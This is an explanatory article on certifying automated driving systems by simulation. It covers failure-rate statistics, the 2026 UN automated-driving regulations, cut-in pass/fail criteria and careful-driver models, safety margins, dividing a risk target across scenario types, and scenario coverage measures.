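# Certifying AI systems by simulation: scenarios, reduced models and systems that change

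## What certification by simulation has to show

Certification by simulation uses computer-simulated trials as evidence that a system is safe enough to enter service. Developers turn to it when real trials would take too long or endanger people, as with automated vehicles, aircraft collision-avoidance equipment and devices that dose insulin automatically. The developer runs the system through many simulated situations, records how often and how badly it fails, and submits the results to an approval authority. The developer also has to give reasons for believing that the simulation resembles the real world, which is most of the difficulty.

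### A car cuts in

An automated vehicle is travelling along a motorway at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) when a car from the next lane, doing 22 metres per second, moves in 25 metres ahead of it. The gap closes at 8 metres per second, so without braking the two would collide in just over three seconds. If the automated vehicle needs one second to recognise the manoeuvre and begin to brake, it has 17 metres left in which to lose 8 metres per second of speed. This requires a steady deceleration of at least 8²/(2 × 17), or about 1.9 m/s², which is ordinary braking. If the initial gap is 12 metres, only 4 metres remain when braking begins, and the required deceleration rises to 8 m/s², which is near the limit of tyres on dry asphalt and beyond it on a wet road.

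The figures are invented, but real cut-ins behave in much the same way. The outcome depends on a few quantities: the gap, the two speeds, the delay and the grip of the road. Most combinations are harmless, and the dangerous ones are clustered in a small range of values that a test driver might not encounter for years.

The system under test is one stated version of the AI system whose safety the developer wants certified, here a particular release of the driving software. Its operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it is meant to work, such as motorways with separated carriageways, speeds up to 130 km/h and no snow. A logical scenario is a type of situation described by parameters with ranges or distributions, such as a cut-in with a gap of 5 to 60 metres and a speed difference of 0 to 15 metres per second. A concrete scenario gives every parameter a fixed value, so a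 simulator can execute it in a single run. The 25-metre and 12-metre cases above are two concrete scenarios of one logical scenario.

A detailed model is the most faithful simulator available for the purpose. For the cut-in, it might generate the camera images and radar echoes that the sensors would receive, run the real driving software on them, and pass the braking command through a model of the brakes, tyres and suspension. Such a simulator is usually slow. A reduced model is a simpler, faster model that replaces it for some or all of the runs. The arithmetic above is an extreme case, replacing the whole perception system with a one-second delay and the brakes and tyres with a constant deceleration. It takes almost no computation, but its results are only as accurate as the assumed one-second delay.

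Verification means checking that a model is implemented and computed correctly, for example that nobody has mixed up kilometres per hour with metres per second. Validation means checking that the model represents its target accurately enough for a stated use. A model can pass every verification check and still be too inaccurate for that use. To validate it, the developer needs evidence from outside the model, such as track measurements of how long the vehicle takes to respond. The range of conditions in which someone has compared the model with its target is called its validation domain. If the response delay was measured only on dry roads, the spray behind a lorry is outside that domain, and the measurements don't show that the model is accurate there.

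Simulation results are one kind of evidence in a safety case, which is a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. An argument must connect these results to the claim.

### Why driving alone cannot settle the matter

The obvious alternative to simulation is to drive the vehicle on the road and compare the rate of deaths with that for human drivers. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock worked out what this would take in a 2016 report for RAND, an American research institute, which is the source of the mileage figure below. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, and in 2013 the 32,719 deaths on their roads came to about 1.09 per 100 million miles. Reported injuries came to 77 per 100 million miles.

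Suppose that a system goes through n independent trials and that each fails with the same unknown probability p. The chance of seeing no failure at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which that chance has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, and so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, which leaves

p ≈ 3/n.

A thousand trials without a failure support, with 95% confidence, an upper limit of about 3 failures per thousand trials, and a million support a limit of about 3 per million. The 95% means that a system with a failure rate above the limit would complete that many trials without a failure less than one time in twenty. It does not mean that this system has a 95% probability of being safe.

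If each mile driven counts as a trial, setting 3/n equal to the human rate of 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per mile gives n ≈ 275 million miles that must be driven without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. When the RAND report appeared, Paddock put the longest test record of any developer at about 1.3 million miles. Using the American rate for 2024, about 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles, lowers the requirement only to 250 million miles.

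Even this understates the problem, because a safe car can easily fail such a test. A car as safe as the average human driver would have three deaths in 275 million miles on average, and would have none only 5% of the time. A car twice as safe would have none about 22% of the time. If there is a single death, whoever was at fault, reaching the same conclusion takes about 435 million miles. Motorways generally have fewer deaths per mile than other roads, so a system that drives only on motorways should be compared with the lower human rate there, which requires more miles.

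Road records become informative much sooner for outcomes more common than death. At 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the same formula requires only about 3.9 million miles without a reported injury. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in the United States, publishes its crash counts beside a benchmark for human drivers. For collisions between vehicles at intersections in which someone reported an injury, Waymo's count is 10 and the benchmark is 262. For head-on collisions in which an airbag deployed, Waymo's count is 6 and the benchmark is 7, and the company does not mark the difference as statistically significant. These are the company's own figures. They come from vehicles already carrying passengers, so such evidence arrives too late for a first approval.

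The formula assumes a single fixed p, but each new software release has its own p. Miles driven by the old release count as evidence about the new one only if there is an argument that the change did not affect the relevant behaviour; otherwise the count restarts at zero. Suppose the developer of the hundred-car fleet issues a new release every month. Each release collects about 1.8 million miles before the next replaces it. If no deaths occur in those miles, the upper limit is about 160 deaths per 100 million miles, some 150 times the human rate. A developer who steadily improves the product may never collect enough miles on any one version to show that it is safe.

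Simulation removes the shortage of trials. The developer can concentrate trials on dangerous cut-ins and repeat them all for each release. But the 3/n limit then applies to the simulated system in simulated traffic, and someone still has to show that the result holds on the road.

### Five links between a simulated run and a safe vehicle

Carrying it over takes five separate claims.

1. The criteria express the requirement. A pass in the simulator has to mean what people mean by safe driving. If the criterion for the cut-in counts only contact with the car ahead, an emergency stop that leaves a following lorry no room is a pass.
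2. The scenarios represent the operating domain. They have to cover the situations that the vehicle will meet and, where the result is a failure rate, in realistic proportions. A collection of cut-ins recorded in dry weather leaves out the wet ones.
3. The detailed model represents the world. Suppose that the simulated radar picks out the merging car half a second earlier than the real one would. In the 12-metre case the simulated vehicle then needs to brake at 4 m/s², while the real vehicle needs 8.
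4. The reduced model represents the detailed model, at least in whatever decides between pass and fail. The costly error is a missed failure, a scenario that the reduced model passes and the detailed model fails. The opposite error, a spurious failure, comes to light as soon as someone repeats the run on the detailed model, whereas nobody has an obvious reason to repeat a pass.
5. The tested system is the one in service. An update, a different sensor or online learning (changes that a system makes to its own behaviour while in service) can each separate the two.

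The conclusion depends on all five claims being true. If one is false, the vehicle may still be safe, but the simulation has not shown it. Small doubts about each claim also add up. If a reviewer puts the chance that any given claim is false at 5%, the chance that at least one of the five is false is about 23% if the errors are independent, and can be as high as 25% if they are not.

Running more simulations does not correct a model that misrepresents the real world. If a vehicle passes all of a million simulated cut-ins, the computed upper limit on its failure rate is 3 per million. But if one real cut-in in a thousand happens on a wet road, and the model wrongly gives the tyres dry grip there, the real vehicle could at worst fail in all of those cases, a failure rate more than three hundred times the computed limit. Ten million more passes on the same model would lower the limit without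 changing the real rate. A statement such as "our system has driven a billion simulated miles" is therefore close to meaningless on its own.

### The United Nations rules of 2026

Approval authorities will soon have to judge such chains of evidence under common international rules. On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the United Nations body that sets vehicle standards, voted for two texts on automated driving, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GTR 26). The two have matching technical requirements and apply to vehicles that can perform the entire driving task within an operational design domain, including those that let the driver look away but may call on the driver to take over again. They do not cover driver-assistance features such as adaptive cruise control.

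The new UN rules for automated vehicles require manufacturers to have an audited safety management system, submit a safety case and monitor their vehicles in service. Manufacturers must also ensure that their test environments, including virtual tools, meet strict credibility criteria, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*. The benchmark is a competent and careful human driver, as the law-firm blog Inside Global Tech explains in *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Japan's co-chair of the drafting group told the World Forum in March that the texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods with pass/fail criteria, according to a session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Siddartha Khastgir, who heads research on safe autonomy at Warwick, called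 the safety-case approach a departure from traditional vehicle regulation in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026). Manufacturers therefore bear much of the responsibility for choosing the tests and arguing that they suffice.

There are two texts because there are two treaties with different members. No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise one another's approvals, so a vehicle approved in one country can be sold in the others without further checks. GTR 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that has no mutual recognition and includes the United States, Canada and China. *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026), an agency report in The Straits Times, says that the parties to the 1958 agreement that took part voted unanimously in favour, and that 13 countries carried a separate vote under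 the 1998 agreement.

After the vote, No. 185 still had to go through a six-month objection period before it could enter into force. The period began when the United Nations (2026) notified the parties of the draft on 30 July 2026, and it runs to 30 January 2027. The regulation is adopted unless more than one-fifth of the parties object, which would take 13 of the 62 parties that The Straits Times counts, and it enters into force on the day it is adopted. A party that objects is not bound by it, and a party that agrees may still give notice that it will not apply the regulation from the date it enters into force. UN News reported in June that the rules would probably enter into force in about a month, but the objection period makes that impossible for No. 185.

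The June vote established GTR 26, but the regulation is not itself law in any country. Each party to the 1998 agreement is expected to start the process of adopting some or all of it into its own rules, and a party that concludes it cannot do so must explain why in writing, according to *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) by NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator. China is already drafting mandatory national standards that build on the text, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). In May, Inside Global Tech reported that the United States had no federal safety rule for automated driving in force. NHTSA has since begun to update its voluntary guidance.

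The legal status of both texts was unchanged by mid-November 2026. The papers listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle rules, include spelling and cross-reference corrections to GTR 26 and a guidance document on applying both texts. The World Forum could adopt that guidance in March 2027. Some of the drafting is still unsettled. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), the United Kingdom pointed out in a paper for an October meeting that some requirements in No. 185 have no matching provision for assessing them. Japan raised the question of end-to-end systems, where a single AI model handles everything from perception to the driving decision, and listed poor reproducibility among the concerns. If such a system can respond differently to two runs of the same cut-in, passing each concrete scenario once is not enough.

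## Turning a safety requirement into a pass or fail criterion

A simulator records positions, speeds and times, not risk. To show by simulation that a vehicle is free of "unreasonable risk", the developer first has to replace that phrase with a calculation on the recorded quantities that gives a pass or a fail.

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets a broad safety requirement and then two successively narrower ones that are easier to check. It applies to automated lane keeping, in which a system drives the car in its lane at up to 130 km/h on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. The system must be free of unreasonable risks, which no simulator can compute directly. It must also cause no collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable", which a simulator could check given a definition of "preventable". For cut-ins, the regulation gives an inequality in closing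 speed and time that any simulator can evaluate on a single run.

### Rates, human drivers and rules

An absolute failure rate is a ceiling on how often something bad may happen. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers the approval of fully automated vehicles in the European Union, gives an indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one in ten million hours. The American rate of 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles comes to about 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour at an average of 25 miles an hour. A ceiling covers every way of failing, and anyone can compare it with accident statistics. But a single run cannot show whether a system meets it, and it makes no allowance for unavoidable collisions. The regulation's figure is also not binding, since a manufacturer may use another metric if it can show that the result is free of unreasonable risk.

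Another kind of benchmark is a human driver. The European Commission defines unreasonable risk as a risk higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations, so whether a system passes depends on which human drivers it is compared with. Accident statistics include drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. The competent and careful driver of the 2026 UN rules is a higher standard, but no accident database lists such drivers separately. One solution is to put a mathematical model of a good driver into the simulated scenario and see whether that driver crashes.

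A rule or behaviour requirement, such as "keep at least 2 metres from the car ahead", needs only one run to check, and two laboratories with the same recording will agree on the outcome. But a vehicle can obey every rule and still crash in a way that no rule covers.

The 2026 rules leave the choice of benchmark open. UNECE, the UN commission that hosts the World Forum, is preparing guidance on the rules. A proposed amendment to its *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes the competent and careful driver as a general concept for comparison. Under the amendment, manufacturers should explain how they apply this concept. They may use a reference driver, behaviour requirements or a combination, with no approach preferred. Authorities will therefore receive cases built on different benchmarks, and passes under different benchmarks will not be equivalent.

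### A careful driver in numbers

An annex to the United Nations regulation offers, as guidance, two models of a competent and careful driver for sorting scenarios into preventable and unpreventable. A scenario is preventable if the model driver avoids the collision, and the automated vehicle then has to avoid it too.

Performance model 1 can only brake. In a cut-in it works as follows.

1. The driver disregards the neighbouring car until its centre is more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane, because cars ordinarily wander by that much.
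2. Recognising the cut-in takes 0.4 seconds. The model counts it as dangerous only if the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed, is below 2 seconds.
3. Another 0.75 seconds pass before the car begins to slow.
4. Braking then builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or 7.6 m/s², on a dry road. The limit is 0.85 g once the other car is fully in front.

At the closing speed of 8 metres per second in the running example, the gap shrinks by 9.2 metres during the 1.15 seconds before braking, by 4.3 metres while the braking builds up, and by 2.2 metres at full braking. The driver therefore needs a gap of about 15.7 metres at the moment the merging car leaves its normal wander. Any cut-in at that closing speed with a shorter gap, such as the 12-metre one, is unpreventable, while the 25-metre one is preventable. The higher braking limit would reduce the required gap by 40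 centimetres.

Performance model 2 simulates a driver who anticipates danger. It first checks whether the merging car will enter the driver's path before the driver has passed it. If so, it computes two danger indices from 0 to 1. The proactive index compares the gap with the distance the driver would need if the other car braked hard to a standstill. The critical index compares the gap with the distance needed to match the other car's current speed. The driver reacts after 0.75 seconds and increases braking at 12.65 m/s³. Comfortable braking is 4 m/s² and maximum braking is 6 m/s². With a gap of 25 metres, the proactive index is 1 and the critical index is 0, so the model sets braking at 4 m/s². With a gap of 12 metres, the critical index is 0.75, so the model sets braking at 4 + 0.75 × (6 − 4) = 5.5 m/s².

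Even at maximum braking this driver needs about 13 metres, so the 12-metre cut-in remains unpreventable. If the gap is measured from the moment each driver starts to react, a 15-metre cut-in is unpreventable for model 1 but preventable for model 2. A developer who may pick either model can therefore exclude some failures from the count by picking model 1.

It is doubtful that the models closely resemble careful drivers. *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* tested both models on 38 cut-ins that had nearly ended in a crash, recorded in SHRP2, a study of everyday driving. The models behaved rather differently from the human drivers, and one of them generally braked later and crashed in three cases where the humans had not. If that model were the benchmark, an automated vehicle would not be failed for crashing in those three cases. However, the sample is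 small, and because it contains only cases where the human avoided a crash, it cannot show how often human drivers fail to do so in similar situations.

The binding requirement for cut-ins contains no human at all. The vehicle must avoid a collision with a slower car that keeps its speed, provided that

time to collision > v/(2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds,

where v is the closing speed in metres per second. Losing v at 6 m/s² takes a distance of v²/12, which at closing speed v corresponds to v/12 seconds, and the 0.35 seconds allow for delay. The clock reading counts at the moment when the merging car's front wheel is 0.3 metres past the lane marking, and the sideways movement must have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds before that. At 8 metres per second the threshold is 1.02 seconds, or 8.1 metres.

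If the gap is 12 metres when the wheel reaches the reference point, the vehicle must avoid the collision. If the gap is 12 metres when the sideways movement starts, 0.72 seconds earlier, it has shrunk to 6.2 metres by the reference point and the requirement does not apply. A scenario file that gives a gap without stating when it applies therefore cannot be used for this test. Even when the inequality is not met, the system may not switch itself off or unreasonably change its strategy. Labelling a collision "unpreventable" does not excuse the system either, because the United Nations text expects automated systems to prevent some collisions that a human could not.

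The EU rule has the same form with a shorter delay. Its threshold at this closing speed is 0.92 seconds in any weather. For a shuttle with standing passengers, who would fall under hard braking, the rule assumes braking of only 2.4 m/s², which raises the threshold to 1.83 seconds, or 14.6 metres. If the gap is 12 metres at the reference point, a car must avoid the collision but the shuttle need not.

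### The safety margin

The result of one run against one requirement is a verdict, pass or fail. The safety margin is a number computed from the same run that is positive if the vehicle met the requirement and negative if it broke it. For the requirement "the gap always exceeds 2 metres", let g(t) be the gap in metres at time t in a run that lasts from 0 to T. The margin is then

m = min [g(t) − 2] over all t from 0 to T.

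The formula takes the minimum because the requirement must always hold, so a single moment below 2 metres violates it. A margin of exactly zero also fails here, because the gap must exceed 2 metres.

Suppose that the automated vehicle closes at 8 metres per second, waits one second, brakes at 4 m/s² until the speeds match, and then holds its speed. The gaps in metres for three initial distances are:

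| Initial gap | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | 4 s | Margin | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 17 | 11 | 9 | 9 | +7 | pass |
| 19 | 11 | 5 | 3 | 3 | +1 | pass |
| 17 | 9 | 3 | 1 | 1 | −1 | fail |

Verdicts alone would show two passes and a fail. An engineer can see from the margins of the two passes that each extra metre of initial gap adds a metre of margin, and that the boundary lies at 18 metres. A search program can look for failures by moving towards scenarios with smaller margins, which it can't do if all it sees is a series of identical passes. Margins also show which passes are unreliable. If the simulated gap could be wrong by 1.5 metres, the pass at 25 metres is secure, but the pass at 19 metres could actually be a fail.

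When a vehicle has to meet several requirements, the overall margin is the smallest of the individual margins. The developer has to scale these first, because half a metre and half a second are not comparable. The gap margin cannot show how severe a collision is, because the gap cannot fall below zero. A light bump and a fatal crash both score −2, so grading them requires the impact speed.

### Dividing a target among scenario types

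Margins and verdicts describe single runs, while a ceiling such as 10⁻⁷ per hour describes all driving. What connects them is a sum over scenario types:

total failure rate = e₁p₁ + e₂p₂ + e₃p₃ + …

Here e is the exposure, the number of times per hour that the vehicle meets a scenario of that type (which developers estimate from recorded traffic), and p is the conditional failure probability, the chance that the vehicle fails once it is in one. If cut-ins may use 2 × 10⁻⁸ failures per hour and occur twice an hour, the permitted failure probability is 2 × 10⁻⁸ / 2 = 10⁻⁸ per cut-in. An invented division of a total of 10⁻⁷ might look like this:

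| Scenario type | Share of the target, per hour | Exposure, per hour | Permitted failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-in | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 2 | 1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Car ahead brakes hard | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.5 | 6 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Stationary obstacle in lane | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.01 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Everything not listed | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | unknown | none set |

The permitted probability is an average over all cut-ins, most of them harmless. If one cut-in in a million is very tight and all failures happen in these tight cut-ins, the vehicle can fail in one in a hundred of them and still pass.

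*When Is an Automated Driving System Safe Enough for Deployment* (Op den Camp, de Gelder and Broos, 2023) uses the same sum with expected harm in place of failure probability. The sum equals the total risk if the scenario types do not overlap and is an upper bound if they do. For example, a cut-in by a car that then brakes hard may be counted twice, which overstates the risk. Because omitting a scenario type understates the risk, the types have to cover the whole operational design domain and situations in which the vehicle leaves it unintentionally. This is why the table includes its last row, although nobody can verify by simulation that the row's share is large enough.

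The permitted probability is sensitive to exposure. Op den Camp and colleagues report 6,316 cut-ins in more than 110,000 kilometres of European motorway driving, which at 100 km/h would be nearly six an hour. At that rate, with the same share of the target, the permitted probability falls to about 3.5 × 10⁻⁹. The road count and the simulation must also use the same definition of a cut-in. If the count includes only close cut-ins but the simulation also includes distant ones, the product of the cut-in rate and the simulated probability will be too low.

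"Failure" also needs a single definition. The European figure counts deaths. If one cut-in collision in a hundred killed one person and the rest killed nobody, a limit of 10⁻⁸ deaths per cut-in would permit 10⁻⁶ collisions per cut-in. If the target counts collisions, and one cut-in in ten million leaves no driver or machine enough room to stop, those cases alone exceed the permitted 10⁻⁸ tenfold. They count towards the rate even if the developer calls them unpreventable. The developer has to either make the car leave more room, for example by slowing down as soon as a neighbouring car begins to drift, or take part of another scenario type's share and meet a stricter limit there.

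### How criteria go wrong

Time to collision is a popular criterion, but it ignores severity. The European Commission defines it as the time until a collision if the speeds do not change. A gap of 4 metres closing at 4 metres per second and a gap of 30 metres closing at 30 metres per second both give one second. Avoiding the first collision takes 2 m/s² of braking, while avoiding the second would take 15 m/s², which no ordinary car can manage. Without braking, the second impact would have 56 times the energy of the first. Calculating the impact speed for each run reveals mild and deadly cases with the same score. The UN and EU inequalities partly correct this because their thresholds rise with closing speed, but they concern whether the vehicle can avoid a collision, not how severe it would be. Op den Camp and colleagues consider such metrics useful in development but argue that no statistical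 analysis can derive the remaining risk from them.

A developer can also fit a threshold to the results. Suppose a developer runs a thousand cut-ins against the 2-metre criterion and twelve fail, the worst with a gap of 1.6 metres. Lowering the criterion to 1.5 metres makes all thousand pass without any change to the vehicle. A reviewer can recognise this when the threshold lies just beyond the worst result, was set after the runs, and has no justification independent of them. Recomputing the verdicts at nearby thresholds shows how much they depend on the choice. A developer sometimes has a good reason to change a criterion late, and should then test the new one on fresh scenarios. The EU rules sensibly require the manufacturer to define acceptance criteria first and derive its validation targets from them. A manufacturer that departs from the listed scenario parameters must document its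 own metrics and assumptions and support them with in-service data.

The third fault is a requirement that rewards needless braking. In the 25-metre cut-in, braking at 4 m/s² gives a margin of +7. Braking at 8 m/s² for two seconds gives +11, so the criterion ranks it higher. But suppose a lorry is following 20 metres behind at the same 30 metres per second, and its driver reacts after one second and brakes at 5 m/s². When the automated vehicle stops braking, the lorry is 6.5 metres away and still closing at 11 metres per second. The lorry needs about 12 metres to slow to the vehicle's speed, so it hits the vehicle.

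A criterion that also includes the gap to the vehicle behind exposes this collision. A vehicle that brakes hard for no reason on an empty road would still pass, however. The developer therefore also needs runs in which the vehicle should do nothing, such as when a neighbouring car wanders 0.3 metres within its lane, and has to count the hard braking in them. The United Nations regulation requires "stable, low-dynamic" behaviour, and after a cut-in the vehicle must restore its following distance without harsh braking unless there is an emergency. A test set of only dangerous cut-ins cannot reveal a breach of the "stable, low-dynamic" requirement in ordinary traffic. Op den Camp and colleagues call it a misconception that only critical situations need testing, because a vehicle that performs badly can make an ordinary situation critical.

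## Choosing scenarios and showing that they cover the operating domain

Simulating a million cut-ins provides no evidence about how a vehicle handles a lost tyre lying in the lane. The developer therefore needs a method for choosing scenarios that reviewers can follow and criticise, and an estimate of what the chosen scenarios miss. Developers usually describe the operational design domain, derive logical scenarios for it, fit distributions to the parameters of those scenarios, and draw concrete scenarios from the distributions.

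### From a sentence to a set of numbers

A description of the domain lists attributes and the values each may take. For the motorway system in the running example, the attributes might be weather (clear, rain or fog, but no snow), light, curvature, slope, speed limit and the kinds of vehicle present. Each value needs a measurable boundary. If the domain includes only light rain, the developer might define light rain as less than 2.5 millimetres an hour, so that a tester knows what rainfall to set in the simulator.

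Developers then describe each type of situation at three levels of detail, a division that comes from PEGASUS, a German research project of the late 2010s on approving automated motorway driving. A functional scenario is a description in words, such as "a slower car from the next lane moves in ahead of the automated vehicle". Engineers and lawyers can agree on it before anyone has measured anything. The other two levels are the logical and the concrete scenario, here for the cut-in:

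| Parameter | Logical scenario | Concrete scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the automated vehicle | 20 to 36 m/s | 30 m/s |
| Speed difference | 0 to 15 m/s | 8 m/s |
| Gap when the sideways movement begins | 5 to 60 m | 12 m |
| Sideways speed of the merging vehicle | 0.3 to 2 m/s | 1 m/s |
| Road surface | dry or wet | wet |
| Merging vehicle | car, lorry or motorcycle | car |

To draw the gap, a program picks a random number between 0 and 1 and finds the gap at the matching percentile of recorded cut-ins. If 7% of recorded gaps are 12 metres or less, a draw of 0.07 gives 12 metres.

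Whether the table is complete depends on the system under test. It omits the merging car's colour, which doesn't affect a radar but may affect a camera. Software can check that a scenario file follows the standard format, but a file can pass that check and still describe two vehicles driving through each other, as *Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles* (2025) points out.

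Later projects and standards have kept the scenario-based approach. VVM (2023), another German project, builds on the PEGASUS method and extends it to city traffic. ISO 34502, an international standard for scenario-based safety evaluation, applies during product development and covers only limited-access highways, according to BSI's *Road vehicles test scenarios for automated driving systems*. ISO 34502 emphasises three categories of function, which are perception, planning and control. For the cut-in, a developer might therefore test spray that hides the merging car, a car that hesitates halfway across the marking, and a wet road that lengthens braking. The standard leaves out misuse, cybersecurity and the user interface, so a developer needs another source for scenarios in which a driver ignores a request to take over. A companion standard, also published by BSI, covers how to evaluate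 the frequency, criticality and complexity of scenarios and the coverage of a set of test cases.

The European SUNRISE project places these steps in a longer workflow. Developers first create scenarios, convert them to a common format and store them in databases. They then query the databases for scenarios that fit the system's domain, set the parameters, allocate each test to a simulator, a test track or a hardware rig, and run it. After that they measure coverage, evaluate the runs, assemble the safety case and decide whether the system passes. If there isn't enough evidence to decide, they return to the query and add tests. The framework also includes monitoring in service and an audit of the manufacturer's safety management.

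### Recorded data, expert knowledge and random generation

Recorded traffic is the only one of these sources that shows how often events occur. A program scans the recordings for every car that crosses a lane marking ahead of the recording vehicle, and stores the gap, the speeds and the other parameters of each event. The program can miss events that do not match its definition. One check is the percentage of relevant road users in the recordings who appear in at least one extracted scenario. If a reversing car appears in none, the list of scenario types is incomplete.

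The frequencies also depend on who was driving. If an automated vehicle keeps a longer distance from the car ahead than the human drivers in the recordings did, other drivers cut in front of it more often, and probably with different gaps. The developer can correct for this only after collecting data with the automated vehicle itself.

Experts can use accident reports and their knowledge of how the sensors work to add hazards that nobody has recorded. An engineer who knows that a radar can lose a motorcycle beside a lorry can write that scenario without waiting for it to happen. But experts tend to think of failures similar to those they have already seen, and they can only guess at frequencies. Random generation, which combines attributes and movements by chance, produces situations that no expert thought of, though many are impossible or absurd. It also doesn't show how often these situations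 occur, so a developer can use them to find failures but has to estimate their frequencies before counting them towards a failure rate.

Once the logical scenarios exist, the developer fits a distribution to the recorded values. One option is to assume a standard shape, such as the normal curve, and fit its mean and spread. Another is kernel density estimation, which places a small bump at each recorded value and adds up the bumps, so the data determine the shape. The choice matters most for short gaps, where there are few data. Suppose that recorded gaps have a mean of 25 metres and a standard deviation of 9. A normal distribution with these values puts 1.7% of gaps below 6 metres. A log-normal distribution, which is skewed towards long gaps, can have the same mean and standard deviation but put only 0.005% there. A few hundred recorded cut-ins would show which curve is closer at 6 metres,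 but they would not settle the question for rarer values.

The developer can measure this uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means refitting the curve to many random resamples of the records and seeing how much the result varies. However, no resample contains a gap shorter than the shortest one recorded, so bootstrapping can understate the uncertainty in the tail.

The fitted distribution can also determine which cut-ins count as "reasonably foreseeable" under UN Regulation No. 157. *Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles* describes a method by Nakamura and colleagues, who fitted a distribution to each cut-in parameter and treated the range containing 99% of it as reasonably foreseeable. Recordings on European motorways show nearly six cut-ins an hour. At that rate, a cut-in falls outside the range for a single parameter once every 17 hours of driving.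 Some of these cut-ins are too distant to be dangerous, but it is hard to defend calling the close ones unforeseeable. Later methods model the extreme values separately.

### Parameters that vary together

The amount of data needed for kernel density estimation grows rapidly with the number of parameters, so developers often assume that the parameters are independent and draw each one separately. This assumption is wrong for cut-ins, because a driver who is much slower than the traffic in the next lane usually waits for a longer gap, while one moving at nearly the same speed may move into a short one.

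Suppose that 7% of cut-ins have a gap of 12 metres or less and 10% have a speed difference of at least 8 metres per second. If a simulation draws the gap and the speed difference independently, 0.7% of its cut-ins will have both. If only 0.1% of recorded cut-ins have both, the simulation contains seven times as many of these dangerous cut-ins as it should and will probably overstate the failure rate.

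A developer might accept such an error because it is on the safe side, but drawing other pairs of parameters independently can have the opposite effect. Suppose that the road is wet in 10% of cut-ins, and that spray delays detection of the merging car in 5%, always on a wet road. Late detection then coincides with poor grip in 5% of real cut-ins. Independent draws would produce the combination in only 0.5%, so the vehicle would brake late on a slippery road a tenth as often in simulation as in real driving.

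The remedy is to draw the parameters from their joint distribution. One way is to draw the road surface first, and then draw the delay and the gap only from records made on that surface. Another is to pick a whole recorded cut-in and vary all its values slightly. The second method keeps the relationships between parameters, but it produces scenarios close to those already recorded.

### What a coverage percentage leaves out

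Alexander and colleagues proposed that a coverage measure for autonomous vehicles should be a percentage and that 100% should be achievable in practice. Kilometres driven and scenarios run don't meet these criteria, because there is no total to divide them by. Someone has to define a total by drawing up a list or a grid, and the percentage then depends on how they drew it.

The simplest measure of coverage is the share of listed domain attributes that occur in at least one scenario. If rain, night and a motorcycle each occur in some scenario, all three count as covered, even if no two of them occur together.

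Pairwise coverage is stricter. It counts the pairs of values that occur together in at least one test. Take four attributes with three values each: weather (clear, rain, fog), light (day, dusk, night), merging vehicle (car, lorry, motorcycle) and road (straight, bend, downhill). There are 3⁴ = 81 full combinations. Four attributes form six pairs of attributes, each with 3 × 3 = 9 pairs of values, so there are 54 pairs of values to cover. One test contains six of them, which means that at least nine tests are necessary, and nine are enough:

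| Test | Weather | Light | Merging vehicle | Road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | clear | day | car | straight |
| 2 | clear | dusk | lorry | bend |
| 3 | clear | night | motorcycle | downhill |
| 4 | rain | day | lorry | downhill |
| 5 | rain | dusk | motorcycle | straight |
| 6 | rain | night | car | bend |
| 7 | fog | day | motorcycle | bend |
| 8 | fog | dusk | car | downhill |
| 9 | fog | night | lorry | straight |

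Running nine tests instead of 81 works well for faults that depend on two conditions, but the nine tests contain only 36 of the 108 possible combinations of three values. They omit a motorcycle merging at night in the rain, which may well be the hardest case for a camera because the motorcycle has a single rear light and the road is wet. The developer also has to remove impossible combinations, such as rain inside a tunnel, from the total, because counting them would lower the coverage percentage without indicating a gap in the tests.

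For continuous parameters, the developer can divide the range into cells and count those that contain a run. Steps of 5 metres in gap and 1 metre per second in speed difference divide the logical cut-in into 11 × 15 = 165 cells. Four more parameters with ten steps each would raise the number to 1.65 million. A single run marks a whole cell as covered, even if the verdict changes inside it. In the braking example of the previous section, the run failed at a gap of 17 metres and passed at 19 metres, and both gaps lie in the cell from 15 to 20 metres. A developer can raise the percentage of cells covered by making the cells bigger. With steps of 11 metres and 5 metres per second there are 15 cells, so 15 runs, one in each cell, are enough for 100% coverage.

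Glasmacher and colleagues treat each recorded scenario as covering a small ellipsoid of parameter space around it, rather than a cell in a fixed grid. They extrapolate how the covered volume grows as scenarios accumulate, then estimate coverage by dividing the current volume by the predicted final volume. The growth curve approaches its limit but never reaches it, so 100% coverage would require infinite data. The estimate also depends on the assumption that the curve follows a cumulative Weibull distribution.

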